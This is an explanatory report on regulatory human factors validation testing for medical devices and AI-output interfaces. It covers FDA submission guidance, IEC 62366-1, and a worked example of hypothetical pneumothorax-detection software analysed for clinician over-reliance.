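# Human factors validation testing as a regulatory requirement for AI interfaces

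## What a human factors validation test is and why regulators ask for one

A human factors validation test is a trial of a product's finished user interface. People who resemble the intended users use it for realistic tasks under realistic conditions, while observers watch for mistakes that could seriously hurt someone. The manufacturer runs the test to show that users can operate the product without making such mistakes. The practice is well established for medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for the results before allowing many higher-risk devices onto the market. The equivalent step in IEC 62366-1, the international standard on medical device usability, is called summative evaluation.

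Most device testing does not involve users. A laboratory test can show that a pump delivers exactly the volume on its display, but not whether a tired nurse will enter the right number.

### Use error and the infusion pump

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets a patient in pain press a button for a small dose of morphine, within limits that a nurse programs. The nurse also enters the concentration of the drug in the cassette, which the pump uses to calculate how much liquid to deliver. If the nurse enters too low a concentration, every later dose is too large by the same factor.

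A healthy 19-year-old woman was on such a pump after a Caesarean section. Her anesthesiologist had ordered 2 mg doses at least six minutes apart, with a limit of 30 mg in four hours. No cassette with 1 mg of morphine per millilitre was available, so the nurse loaded one with 5 mg per millilitre. The evidence suggests that the pump remained set to 1 mg per millilitre. At that setting, each "2 mg" dose contained 10 mg, and the four-hour limit, calculated from the same wrong figure, would have allowed 150 mg. About an hour before the woman's death, another nurse noted that she had received 20 mg, when the true amount was closer to 100 mg. She died seven and a half hours after the infusion began. Tests on 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps found no hardware or software failure that could explain the overdose. The nurse who programmed the pump had a spotless record and had done the same task at least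 50 times a year.

In *Point-Counterpoint on PCA Pump Safety*, the human factors engineer Kim Vicente (2000) traced the danger of this model, the Abbott Lifecare 4100, to a single screen. In two of the pump's three configurations, the concentration screen opened at the lowest value, 0.1 mg per millilitre, which the nurse could accept or change with arrow keys. Morphine commonly came in concentrations of 1 and 5 mg per millilitre, so a nurse who accepted the opening value would set the pump to deliver ten or fifty times the intended dose. (The factory configuration opened at 1, which would fit the death just described.) Vicente rejected the argument that accepting a value was an active decision and that the nurse must therefore have looked at it. Pressing a button, he replied, does not show what a person has looked at or thought about. The manufacturer had also stressed the need for well-educated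 staff. Vicente agreed that training was necessary but said it was not sufficient, because attentive, well-trained people still make slips.

An experiment by Vicente and his colleagues supports this. *Human Factors Engineering Can Improve Patient Safety* describes how they designed a new interface for the same pump, cutting the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12, and compared it with a simulation of the existing one. The participants were professional nurses who averaged more than five years of experience with the old design and had half an hour with the new one. The new design eliminated the dangerous concentration errors that occurred with the old one. Vicente concluded that negligence and incompetence were not the cause, because changing the design should have made no difference if people were to blame.

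That claim is a little too strong. Carelessness and a badly designed screen can both contribute to the same error, and a laboratory comparison cannot show how many deaths the new screens would prevent on a ward. But for a regulator, it is enough that the manufacturer could prevent the error by changing the design, and that five years of experience had not eliminated it.

FDA had been moving to the same view. In its primer *Do It By Design*, FDA warned that misleading or illogical interfaces can cause even the most skilled users to make errors. It traced this idea to the Second World War, when poorly designed cockpit controls and displays led pilots to make mistakes. Manufacturers later carried out 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and FDA concluded that many of the problems, across manufacturers and pump types, appeared to come from deficient design and engineering.

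The vocabulary changed along with the view, from "user error", which blames the user, to *use error*, which makes no judgement about fault. A use error is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Sabotage and reckless disregard are classed separately as abnormal use.

There are two reasons to test a design before sale instead of waiting for incident reports and correcting it then. First, most incidents are never reported. Vicente cites studies in which 12 to 82 adverse drug events went unreported for every one that was reported. Second, use errors are hard to predict. FDA observed in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many use errors come to light only when somebody simulates the use of the device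 and watches. FDA therefore told manufacturers to give more weight to how badly an error could hurt someone than to guesses about how often it would happen.

### The interface, formative evaluation and the validation test

The *user interface* is everything through which the user and product interact, including the screen, controls, alarms, packaging, labelling and training. The test therefore covers the manual as well.

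FDA ranks risk controls in an order of preference taken from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices. The best control is a design that makes the error impossible, such as a connector that fits only the right socket. Protective measures such as interlocks and alerts come second, and information, meaning warnings, instructions and training, comes last. FDA ranks information last because users have to remember it or look it up, the labelling may not be at hand, and what people learn in training fades.

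Testing happens at two stages, for different reasons. *Formative evaluation* takes place during design, to find problems and fix them. It can be informal: a few users, a rough mock-up, a conversation about what confused them. Even the company's own employees can take part, though they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. The validation test comes at the end, and its conditions are stricter. FDA lists four:

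- the participants represent the actual users;
- they perform every critical task;
- the interface is the final design;
- the conditions are realistic enough for the results to carry over to actual use.

A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if a user did it wrongly or not at all. Some critical tasks are physical, such as connecting a tube. Others are *knowledge tasks*, which involve finding, understanding or interpreting information. If a manufacturer skips formative work and then discovers design flaws in its validation test, FDA considers that test a formative evaluation. The manufacturer must still fix the flaws and validate the design.

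### How the requirement developed

In the United States, the requirement grew out of recall statistics. Poor product design caused 45 to 50 percent of device recalls from 1985 to 1989, according to FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule*. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which gave FDA authority over how manufacturers design devices as well as how they build them. FDA issued the resulting *design controls* on October 7, 1996, and they took effect on June 1, 1997. These are rules for planning, checking and documenting a design.

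Those rules required human factors work only implicitly. They obliged manufacturers to address the needs of users and patients, and to test production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. FDA was more explicit in the preamble, writing that manufacturers should conduct human factors studies and tests from the early stages of design until the interface was fixed, and should include the hazards of "user error", as the agency still called it, in their risk analysis.

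The international standard came a decade later, in October 2007, when the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), working with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), published the first IEC 62366. A two-part version began to replace it in 2015, with the requirements in IEC 62366-1 and a tutorial on meeting them in IEC 62366-2. A June 2020 amendment to Part 1 dealt with 22 issues that practitioners had found, but did not fundamentally change the process. Manufacturers have a good reason to follow the standard, because the usability of a compliant device is presumed to be acceptable for safety unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2007) granted this presumption only if the manufacturer followed the process and also met the acceptance criteria in its validation plan. The scope clause of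 IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020) mentions only compliance with the process, though that process includes summative evaluation.

FDA published detailed guidance on the process on February 3, 2016, replacing its July 2000 guidance. Such guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law. On May 29, 2026, FDA announced final guidance on the human factors information that belongs in a marketing submission (FDA, 2026). In August, it issued *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), a revision of the 2016 text. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, compared the two versions and found updated definitions but a largely unchanged process. The underlying regulation has also changed. The Quality Management System Regulation has replaced the 1996 framework,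 and its design requirements draw on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices.

### What changes when the product shows AI output

The patient died because the nurse entered the wrong number into the pump. If the nurse had entered 5, the pump would have delivered the morphine as ordered. With a product that shows AI output, a user can open the right patient's file, press the right buttons, read the display correctly, and still cause harm by believing output that is wrong.

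The early standard left out that kind of mistake, because its 2007 scope clause excluded "clinical decision-making relating to the use of a medical device". That exclusion is sensible for a pump, where the doctor's choice of drug is separate from the nurse's programming, but it is hard to apply to a device that exists to influence the decision. The scope clause of the 2020 edition drops the exclusion but doesn't mention reliance on a machine's judgement. FDA's 2016 guidance provides a firmer basis for covering such mistakes, because it counts failures to interpret or understand information among use-related hazards and excludes from use error only results caused by device failure *alone*. When a doctor acts on a wrong output, the harm usually results from both the output and the doctor's acceptance of it.

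This problem arose earlier in aviation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to control their airspeed and did not realise that they had misconfigured it, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. The wrong setting was a familiar use error, like the nurse's. The pilots' failure to watch the airspeed was a different problem, which arose because they thought the auto-throttle was controlling it.

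The worked example from here on is an invented device, software that looks for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Its users are emergency physicians, from trainees to doctors with decades of practice, who often have to act on an X-ray before a radiologist has reported on it. They work at a shared workstation in a noisy department and are frequently interrupted.

The X-ray fills most of the screen, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 appears in the corner for every image. When the score is 50 or higher, a coloured outline also appears around the suspect area. One button hides the outline so that the physician can see the lung underneath. The physician then decides whether to put a drain into the chest, order more imaging, keep the patient under observation or send them home. A missed pneumothorax can grow until it compresses the heart and the other lung, and a needless drain can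 injure a healthy lung or cause bleeding.

There is very little here to operate wrongly. Nearly all the work consists of knowledge tasks, and the one that matters most is deciding how far to go along with the software. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI's output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A physician can fail at this in two ways:

| | Physician accepts the output | Physician rejects the output |
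|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output too much weight, and it produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the user acts on a wrong output. For example, the software outlines a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the physician puts in a drain. In an *error of omission*, the user misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, a small pneumothorax scores 31, so no outline appears, and the physician sends the patient home but might have spotted it on an X-ray without the software. Test planners can easily overlook omissions because nothing on the screen seems to call for a response.

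Over-reliance is an event that an observer can count, and automation bias is one explanation for it. There are others. For example, a trainee who cannot read the X-ray unaided may accept a wrong outline because they have no grounds to dispute it. Neither term covers everything that can go wrong between clinicians and AI. Ong and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Once the AI was gone, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower. That looks like a loss of skill over time, which a single test session before sale would not reveal.

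Lawmakers worried about over-reliance more often choose an *information mandate*, a rule that requires facts, warnings or explanations without requiring proof that they change what users do. An *outcome test mandate* requires evidence from real users that the interface produces a stated level of understanding or performance. The maker of the pneumothorax software could satisfy an information mandate by warning in the manual that the software misses some small pneumothoraces. To satisfy an outcome test mandate, the maker would have to show how often physicians still find the ones the software misses.

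## Establishing whether a test is required and what must be submitted

Before selling its software in the United States, the maker of the pneumothorax software must determine whether it has to test the interface with physicians and how much of the evidence it has to send to FDA. The answers come from different documents with different legal force. A company that confuses the two questions may skip a required test because it does not have to submit the results.

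### Binding rules, guidance and standards

None of the requirements described here apply to software outside the legal definition of a medical device, even if many people act on its output. In the United States, that definition is in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

For software inside the definition, the basic duty comes from the Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2026. The regulation incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, which gives that international standard the force of US law. Clause 7.3.3 requires manufacturers to include usability among their *design inputs*, the requirements that a design has to meet. Clause 7.3.7 requires *design validation*, which means showing that the product is fit for its intended use. Neither clause explicitly requires a human factors validation test or specifies how many users should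 take part.

In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall for industry held on July 22, FDA's human factors staff explained that they read these clauses as neither exempting any device from human factors work by definition nor requiring it of any. Manufacturers subject to the design clauses must follow their own procedures for deciding when to run a validation test. This is a fair account of the quality regulation but too broad as a statement of the law, because a separate regulation requires the test for some types of device.

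Guidance has less force than regulation. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines "should" in such documents as a suggestion or recommendation. This leaves manufacturers some freedom, but a reviewer who expected a study can pause the review and ask for one.

IEC 62366-1 is voluntary in the United States. FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can declare conformity to it, and FDA recommends attaching supporting documents. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), the draft of this year's submission guidance, cites the 2015 edition with its 2020 amendment. FDA drew several definitions from the standard but warned that its own wording may not be identical. A declaration of conformity therefore helps an application but does not answer every question FDA may ask about users.

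### Special controls that require a usability test

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For class II, the middle class, it can set *special controls*, which are requirements that every device of a particular type must meet. The final submission guidance distinguishes these from recommendations. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes FDA as writing that manufacturers "should" follow recommendations for their type of device and "must" follow requirements.

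Some of the clearest requirements apply to electrocardiograph (ECG) software sold over the counter. An FDA order from January 2022, *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use*, put this software in class II and codified its special controls at 21 CFR 870.2345. The best-known example is the Apple Watch's ECG app, the subject of Citeline's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App*.

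*Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to test the software both clinically and with users. The clinical tests must show that it can obtain a usable ECG and establish how well its detection algorithm performs. According to the summary of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the user testing is meant to show that people can interpret the output correctly and understand when to seek medical care.

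A related rule, 21 C.F.R. § 870.2790, covers software that analyzes pulse readings from a light sensor to detect irregular heart rhythms. Manufacturers must use human factors testing to show that the user "can correctly use the device based solely on reading the device labeling" and can correctly interpret its output.

These mandates, already in force, require outcome tests for an algorithm's output. They also treat the algorithm's accuracy and the user's understanding as separate things to prove. But a user can interpret an output correctly without relying on it appropriately. Someone can understand what "irregular rhythm" means and still be wrong to believe it, and few people could check the trace themselves. The wording about seeking medical care comes closer to addressing appropriate reliance. A person with chest pain who stays at home because a watch shows a normal rhythm is relying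 on it too much, and a test could catch that if the manufacturer includes such a scenario.

FDA has since classified a type of machine learning software for heart disease. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of the device centre's announcements, dates the Federal Register classification of "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" to September 10, 2026. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* places the type in class II with special controls and uses one product, Viz HCM, to describe it. Viz HCM analyses adults' ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. It runs alongside standard care, and clinicians are not supposed to use it to rule out the disease. The maker of a similar product should read the special controls in the classification order before the submission guidance, because any user testing they require is compulsory regardless of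 what the guidance recommends.

The pneumothorax software would probably count as radiological computer-assisted detection and diagnosis software. The special controls for that type, in 21 CFR 892.2090, require evidence that readers detect and diagnose better with the software's help. That means doing a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI. The reader study doesn't replace a human factors validation test, which is used to identify mistakes that could hurt a patient and find out why users made them.

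Some of these products might no longer need a submission. In a notice of December 29, 2025, FDA (2025) invited comments on a petition to exempt four types of radiology software, including this one, from premarket notification under certain conditions. With an exemption, FDA would no longer review the evidence before sale, but manufacturers would still have to meet their duties under the quality regulation.

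### Decision Points A to D

FDA's guidance of May 29, 2026 is about what to put in an application. It covers four routes to market:

- premarket notification, or *510(k)*, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the *predicate*;
- a *De Novo* request, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk;
- *premarket approval*, or PMA, for the highest-risk devices;
- a humanitarian device exemption, for devices that treat rare conditions.

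According to FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the agency issued a draft list in February 2016 of the device types that most needed human factors review. In December 2022, it replaced the list with a draft flowchart that could be applied to any device, then revised the flowchart after public comment. FDA does not expect the newly recommended information in applications it received before August 1, 2026.

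The flowchart has four decision points and sorts each application into one of three *human factors submission categories*.

Decision Point A separates modified devices from new ones. A product also counts as modified if the company already sells another device with the same or a similar interface and wants to reuse that device's human factors evidence. Modified devices go on to Decision Point B, and new ones skip to C.

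At decision point B, the company checks whether it has changed the user interface, the intended users, the uses, the use environments, the training or the labelling. If it has changed none of them, the application is in Category 1. FDA's example is an improved detection algorithm with no change to the screen.

Decision Point C depends on the use-related risk analysis, which is a table of tasks, possible errors and resulting harms. A new device moves on to Decision Point D if it has any critical tasks, and a modified device does if the change adds a critical task or affects an existing one. Any other device at this point is Category 2. FDA's example is an implanted infusion pump modified to have a larger reservoir. The software and labelling have to show the new volume, but physicians program the pump and calculate doses as before.

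When there are critical tasks, the company decides at Decision Point D whether FDA needs to see test data. It weighs the interface's history with the same users and uses, its complexity, and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. If the company decides not to send data, it is in Category 2 and must explain why; otherwise it is in Category 3.

In one of FDA's examples, a new single-use blood lancet has critical tasks, but its blade retracts automatically after one puncture and similar lancets have been on sale for years, so it belongs in Category 2. In another, the maker of the implanted pump replaces the physician's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen and new icons. That application belongs in Category 3 because the change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors.

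The contents of the application build up from one category to the next. FDA's slides for the town hall set them out by section of the human factors report:

| Section of the report | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusion and high-level summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Intended users, uses, environments and training | | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Description of the user interface | | Yes | Yes |
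| 4. Known use problems | | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Preliminary analyses and evaluations | | | Yes |
| 6. Hazards and risks of use | | | Yes |
| 7. Critical tasks | | | Yes |
| 8. Validation test of the final design | | | Yes |

In Category 1, the summary can be two paragraphs. FDA's sample text states that the intended users can use the device without serious use errors, then explains why the change does not affect that conclusion. Category 2 also needs a rationale for answering "no" at decision point C or D. *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA Submission*, from humanfactors.ca, says that section 1 should name the category and justify the amount of information in every category. Applicants can refer to human factors material they have already sent FDA instead of resubmitting it.

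### The pneumothorax software in the flowchart

If the company has never sold anything similar, its software counts as new at Decision Point A. The company then goes straight to Decision Point C, where it must check for critical tasks.

Critical tasks are not hard to find. A physician who takes a score of 31 to mean that nothing is wrong can send home a patient whose lung is still collapsing. The definition of a critical task depends on harm, and in the 2022 draft FDA counted compromised medical care as a form of harm. The company would therefore have difficulty arguing that no task is critical because the software only advises and the physician decides.

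The company has a stronger argument at D. The screen shows an X-ray, an outline and a number, and has one button. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) quotes the final guidance's description of a complex interface, which covers programming, monitoring, maintenance and systems with many steps. By that description, the pneumothorax software is nearly as simple as the lancet. The company could add that hospitals already use similar software and that few people have complained about the screens.

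The comparison with the lancet fails because the lancet's blade retracts regardless of what the user is thinking. The controls against over-reliance here are a warning in the manual and a button that hides the outline, and both depend on a physician already having doubts. Nobody has yet shown that they lead anyone to reject a wrong outline.

A clean complaint record is also weaker evidence for diagnostic software than for a lancet. When a physician agrees with the software and both are wrong, the case is likely to be recorded as a missed diagnosis, if anyone notices the error. There is little reason to report it to the manufacturer because it doesn't look like an interface problem.

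The final guidance also lists circumstances that favour testing. According to humanfactors.ca, these include novel technology, greater possible harm, and a use environment that differs from that of other devices of the same type. For example, a noisy emergency department is a different environment if the comparable products were made for radiologists in a quiet reading room. At the town hall, FDA staff declined to define complexity, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex.

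So the company should plan for Category 3. If it disagrees, it can put its argument to FDA through the pre-submission programme before filing, which is much cheaper than learning during the review that FDA doesn't accept it.

The result would probably be the same if the company already sold the software to radiologists with an identical screen. The product would count as modified at Decision Point A, but at B the users and the environment would have changed. At C the change would affect the most important critical task, because emergency physicians are generally less able than radiologists to see that an outline is wrong. The company could reuse its evidence from radiologists on finding the button or reading the score, but it would need new evidence on whether emergency physicians know when to disagree with the software.

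### What Decision Point D changed

The 2022 draft had no Decision Point D. It placed any new device with a critical task in Category 3, along with any modification that affected a critical task. Even a lancet has critical tasks, so manufacturers of ordinary devices might have had to submit a validation test.

Consultants have mostly welcomed the change. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, sees more room to justify omitting new test data, especially for modified devices and for interfaces that people have long used safely. Her team at Emergo by UL, which advises manufacturers on human factors, had already justified such omissions successfully many times, so in her view FDA has made an existing practice official. However, where a modification affects critical tasks, FDA wants the rationale to include "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective" (quoted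 in Al-Faruque).

Lenz is less sure that the burden will decrease. FDA's electronic application form now requires the applicant to choose a human factors category, which brings the subject into every review, and she thinks more devices may need a validation test as a result. In her experience, reviewers expect to see human factors results, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to provide them on request. She also notes that FDA recommends in a footnote that manufacturers keep human factors information whether or not they submit it, which she thinks could lead to closer scrutiny during inspections under the quality regulation.

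Both accounts rest on professional experience and date from the week FDA published the guidance, about two months before the agency began to apply it on August 1. They are compatible, because Decision Point D may well spare lancet makers a study while the new form leads other companies to consider human factors for the first time. Makers of AI interfaces have less to gain from Decision Point D than most companies, because a "no" there depends on a history of safe use and on proven risk controls, and a new AI product usually has neither.

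A device's category determines which documents the company submits, but does not affect which human factors processes the company should carry out. The separate guidance on applying human factors covers those processes. When a questioner at the town hall asked whether a Category 1 device had to meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3, FDA's Andrea Fiala said that it did. Following the submission guidance also does not show that a manufacturer has complied with ISO 13485, which FDA's staff described as outside that guidance's scope.

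This leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement. In Category 1 or 2, the company decides whether to run a test, keeps the records, and may never have to show them unless a reviewer or inspector asks. That seems reasonable for a lancet but is more worrying for AI output, because a company can persuade itself to answer "no" at Decision Point C by treating the physician's judgement as somebody else's responsibility.

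### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued on January 7, 2025, deals more directly with reliance on AI output, but FDA has not finalised it. The agency had planned to do so in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2, 2026 that the guidance was again among the agency's top priorities, this time for fiscal 2027. Until FDA finalises it, the draft has no authority beyond showing how the agency was thinking in early 2025.

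Appendix D of the draft covers *usability evaluation* for devices that have no critical task and so may not need a validation report. The manufacturer may still rely on information to control a lesser risk, such as an on-screen note about a known weakness of the model. If the manufacturer tests users to support that control, FDA recommends showing that they can "both find and apply the information". The manufacturer should fix the protocol and analysis plan in advance and explain why the method suits the purpose. The relevant risks include any from misuse or misinterpretation, not only those that could cause serious harm.

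Finding information in a manual is a different skill from applying it. For example, a simpler product might estimate whether a patient took a deep enough breath for an X-ray, where the worst result of a mistake is a second X-ray. Its manual might warn that the estimate is unreliable for patients lying down. Asking physicians to locate that warning would show only whether they can find it. To show that they apply it, the tester would need to include an X-ray of a patient lying down, say nothing about the manual, and see whether they disregard the estimate.

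The appendix's reasoning also applies to riskier devices. FDA observes that some models are simple enough for a user to follow, while the basis of a deep neural network's recommendation may be impossible to explain completely, even with full information about its inputs and weights. Users may then be unable to check the output independently. This is harder when users have little training in interpreting such output, they have to act urgently, no evident biological mechanism connects the input to the result, or the model changes through updates. Emergency physicians looking for a collapsed lung have to act urgently, and some have little training in AI.

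For more complex devices with several risk controls in sequence, FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next. This comes close to measuring reliance, but the draft does not recommend that manufacturers include wrong outputs among the cases or set a limit on how often users may accept them. In another appendix, FDA warns that explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users unless they are designed and validated for those users. The coloured outline on the X-ray is such a visualisation, so its maker has reason to test it even under the draft's looser approach.

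FDA will have to update the draft before finalizing it. The text refers to the 1996 design controls, which the new quality regulation has replaced. It also calls for human factors validation whenever a manufacturer identifies a critical task, and omits the considerations in Decision Point D.

### The European Union

The EU has no counterpart to FDA's flowchart. Annex I of its Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, sets out general safety and performance requirements that bind manufacturers directly. To address use error, Section 5 of the annex requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a device's ergonomic features and the environment in which people use it, and to consider users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training.

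For devices that laypeople use, section 22 also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of error in handling the device and, where applicable, in interpreting the results. This explicitly covers how users interpret results from a heart-rhythm app. For the pneumothorax software, which physicians use, a regulator would have to rely on the general wording of section 5. That wording seems broad enough to cover a physician who misunderstands a confidence score, but it is less clear whether it covers one who understands the score and trusts it too much.

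Neither section prescribes a test with users. Manufacturers are under pressure to run one because their technical documentation has to show how they meet each requirement that applies. Under Annex II, the documentation for software normally includes summary results of testing before release, both in-house and in a simulated or actual user environment. For most diagnostic software, the evidence is reviewed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state designates to assess devices.

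Manufacturers usually produce that evidence by following IEC 62366-1, but the Regulation does not name it. Under Article 8, if a manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, its device is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard has this effect only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The lists the Commission published for the Regulation in 2021 and 2022 together included ISO 13485 and ISO 14971, but not the European version of IEC 62366-1. The Commission amends the list from time to time, so a manufacturer has to check it when preparing an application.

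IEC 62366-1 contains its own presumption of acceptable usability, but this does not replace a listing, because a standards body cannot decide what satisfies EU law. An unlisted standard is still relevant because Annex I requires manufacturers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a notified body is likely to treat the 2015 edition, with its 2020 amendment, as the state of the art. A company that leaves out the summative evaluation would need other convincing evidence that physicians can use its software safely. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties.

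## Working out how users could go wrong with an AI output

The maker of the pneumothorax software has to analyse how physicians could go wrong to decide which situations to test them in, whether the evidence is for FDA or a notified body. A test sometimes exposes mistakes that nobody predicted, but it cannot show whether physicians would believe a wrong outline if every outline in it is right. The company therefore needs to decide early whether believing wrong output counts as a mistake in using the device.

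### The steps before testing in IEC 62366-1

IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the consolidated text of IEC 62366-1, sets out five steps that lead to the choice of test scenarios. The manufacturer first writes a *use specification*, which describes the intended users, the patients, the setting and how the device works. For the pneumothorax software, this specification would limit use to patients aged 18 or over, because the manufacturer trained the model only on adults' X-rays.

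For an AI product, the use specification should also state what the physician contributes. "The physician reads the X-ray, then checks the software's result" describes a different job from "the physician looks where the software points", even if the screen is identical. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues make seven recommendations in *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a guide published in *NEJM AI*. According to TU Dresden (2026), where several of them work, one is to define the users, the context, and which tasks belong to people and which to the system. The university also reports that they still plan to try out the recommendations in pilot projects, so for now the guide is expert advice. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA similarly asks manufacturers to describe the device's intended role in decisions and how much it automates compared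 with current care.

The manufacturer then identifies the features of the interface that affect safety and the errors they could cause. Here the features are the outline, the score and the button that hides the outline. The absence of an outline also counts, since physicians will read meaning into it.

The company then identifies known and foreseeable hazards. It can search complaint files and FDA's database of adverse events, and watch physicians use similar software already on sale.

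The fourth step is to describe *hazard-related use scenarios*, sequences of events in which a use error could lead to harm. For example, a doctor near the end of a night shift opens the X-ray of a 24-year-old with chest pain. The software gives it a score of 31 and draws no outline. A nurse interrupts twice. The doctor glances at the lungs, sees nothing marked and sends the patient home.

FDA describes two methods for finding such scenarios. In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, the analyst takes each user action and works out how it could go wrong. In a *fault tree analysis*, the analyst starts from a hazard and works back to its possible causes. Fault trees are particularly useful for AI output because an analyst who starts from "a patient with a collapsed lung goes home" soon arrives at the missing outline, which an analyst listing button presses may never consider.

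In the fifth step, the manufacturer selects the scenarios for the final test. It can include them all or choose a subset according to how severe the harm could be.

None of these steps was written with AI in mind, but practitioners seem to think they still work. In *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), specialists from companies including Siemens, Philips and Stryker kept the standard's process and added factors specific to AI at each step.

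### FDA's use-related risk analysis

FDA wants the results of this kind of analysis in a table, the use-related risk analysis or URRA. At the July 2026 town hall, FDA said that the table should cover all user tasks, critical or not, and that manufacturers should keep updating it as they discover new risks. The template on FDA's slides has a column for each stage from the task to the harm, followed by the risk control and the method of showing that the control works. For the pneumothorax software, five of the rows might look like this:

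| | User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm (severity, 1 to 5) | Risk control | Validation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Check an X-ray that has no outline | Takes the missing outline as an all-clear and overlooks a visible pneumothorax | Patient goes home untreated | Lung collapses further and compresses the heart; death (5) | Software withholds its output until the physician records a reading | Scenario 1: software misses a pneumothorax |
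| **2** | Judge an outlined area | Accepts an outline around a skin fold | Patient with healthy lungs receives a chest drain | Lung injury or bleeding (4) | Button that hides the outline | Scenario 2: software outlines a skin fold |
| **3** | Interpret the confidence score | Reads 55 as a small collapse, although the score does not measure size | Physician delays treating a large pneumothorax | Lung collapses further; death (5) | Explanation beside the score | Knowledge task 1: physician explains a score of 55. Scenario 3: large pneumothorax with that score |
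| **4** | Respond to an outline | Dismisses a correct outline after seeing many false ones | Patient goes home untreated | As in row 1 (5) | Higher threshold for showing an outline | Scenario 4: correct outline after a run of false ones |
| **5** | Check that the software suits the patient | Relies on the output for a nine-year-old | Unreliable output guides treatment | Missed pneumothorax or needless drain; death (5) | Software reads the patient's age from the image file and withholds its output | Scenario 5: a child's X-ray among the adults' |

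All five are critical tasks. The last column links each risk control to a part of the validation test, so a reviewer can see at once if a serious error has no test scenario.

Fixing the error in one row can also make another error more likely or create a new one. Raising the threshold in row 4 from 50 to 70 would produce fewer false outlines but leave more real pneumothoraces unmarked, making the error in row 1 more likely. If the output is withheld, as in row 1, a hurried physician might enter "no pneumothorax" on every X-ray just to see the score, and that error needs its own row.

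### Why severity counts for more than probability

The template has no column for probability. Device makers used to rate each use error for likelihood and severity, then multiply the two ratings to get a *risk priority number*. MedTech Intelligence describes that approach as outdated for use errors.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can rank a nuisance above an error that could kill. On scales of 1 to 5, a potentially fatal error that seems very unlikely scores 5 × 1 = 5, while a frequent nuisance, such as having to reopen a file, might score 2 × 4 = 8. The ranking depends heavily on the likelihood rating, which is mostly a guess for a new interface.

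With AI output, part of the probability is known, which can make the guess look better than it is. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1 percent of them show a pneumothorax, and the software misses one in ten of those. The number of patients who go home because a physician accepted a miss is then:

20,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × *a* = 20*a*

Here *a* is the share of misses that physicians accept. The company can estimate the other figures from hospital records and from tests of the algorithm, but nobody knows *a* before watching physicians use the software. The answer is two patients a year if *a* is 0.1 and 16 if it is 0.8. The share may also rise as the software improves, because physicians have less reason to check a product that is rarely wrong.

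ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, pointed out the missing probability column when it asked FDA to align its terms with ISO 14971. That standard defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and FDA included both in its own 2022 definition of use-related risk. ISPE is right about the name, since a table without probability is closer to an analysis of hazards than of risks. But at this stage the company uses the table to decide what to test, and severity is the safer guide for that. Probability matters later, when the company has test results and must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

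Ranking errors by severity is less useful for diagnostic software, because almost any misunderstanding of a diagnosis could kill somebody. Four of the five rows get the highest rating, so severity separates these errors from trivial ones but gives little help in choosing between them. The company would do better to test all five than to look for reasons to drop one.

### Risks from missing or misunderstood information

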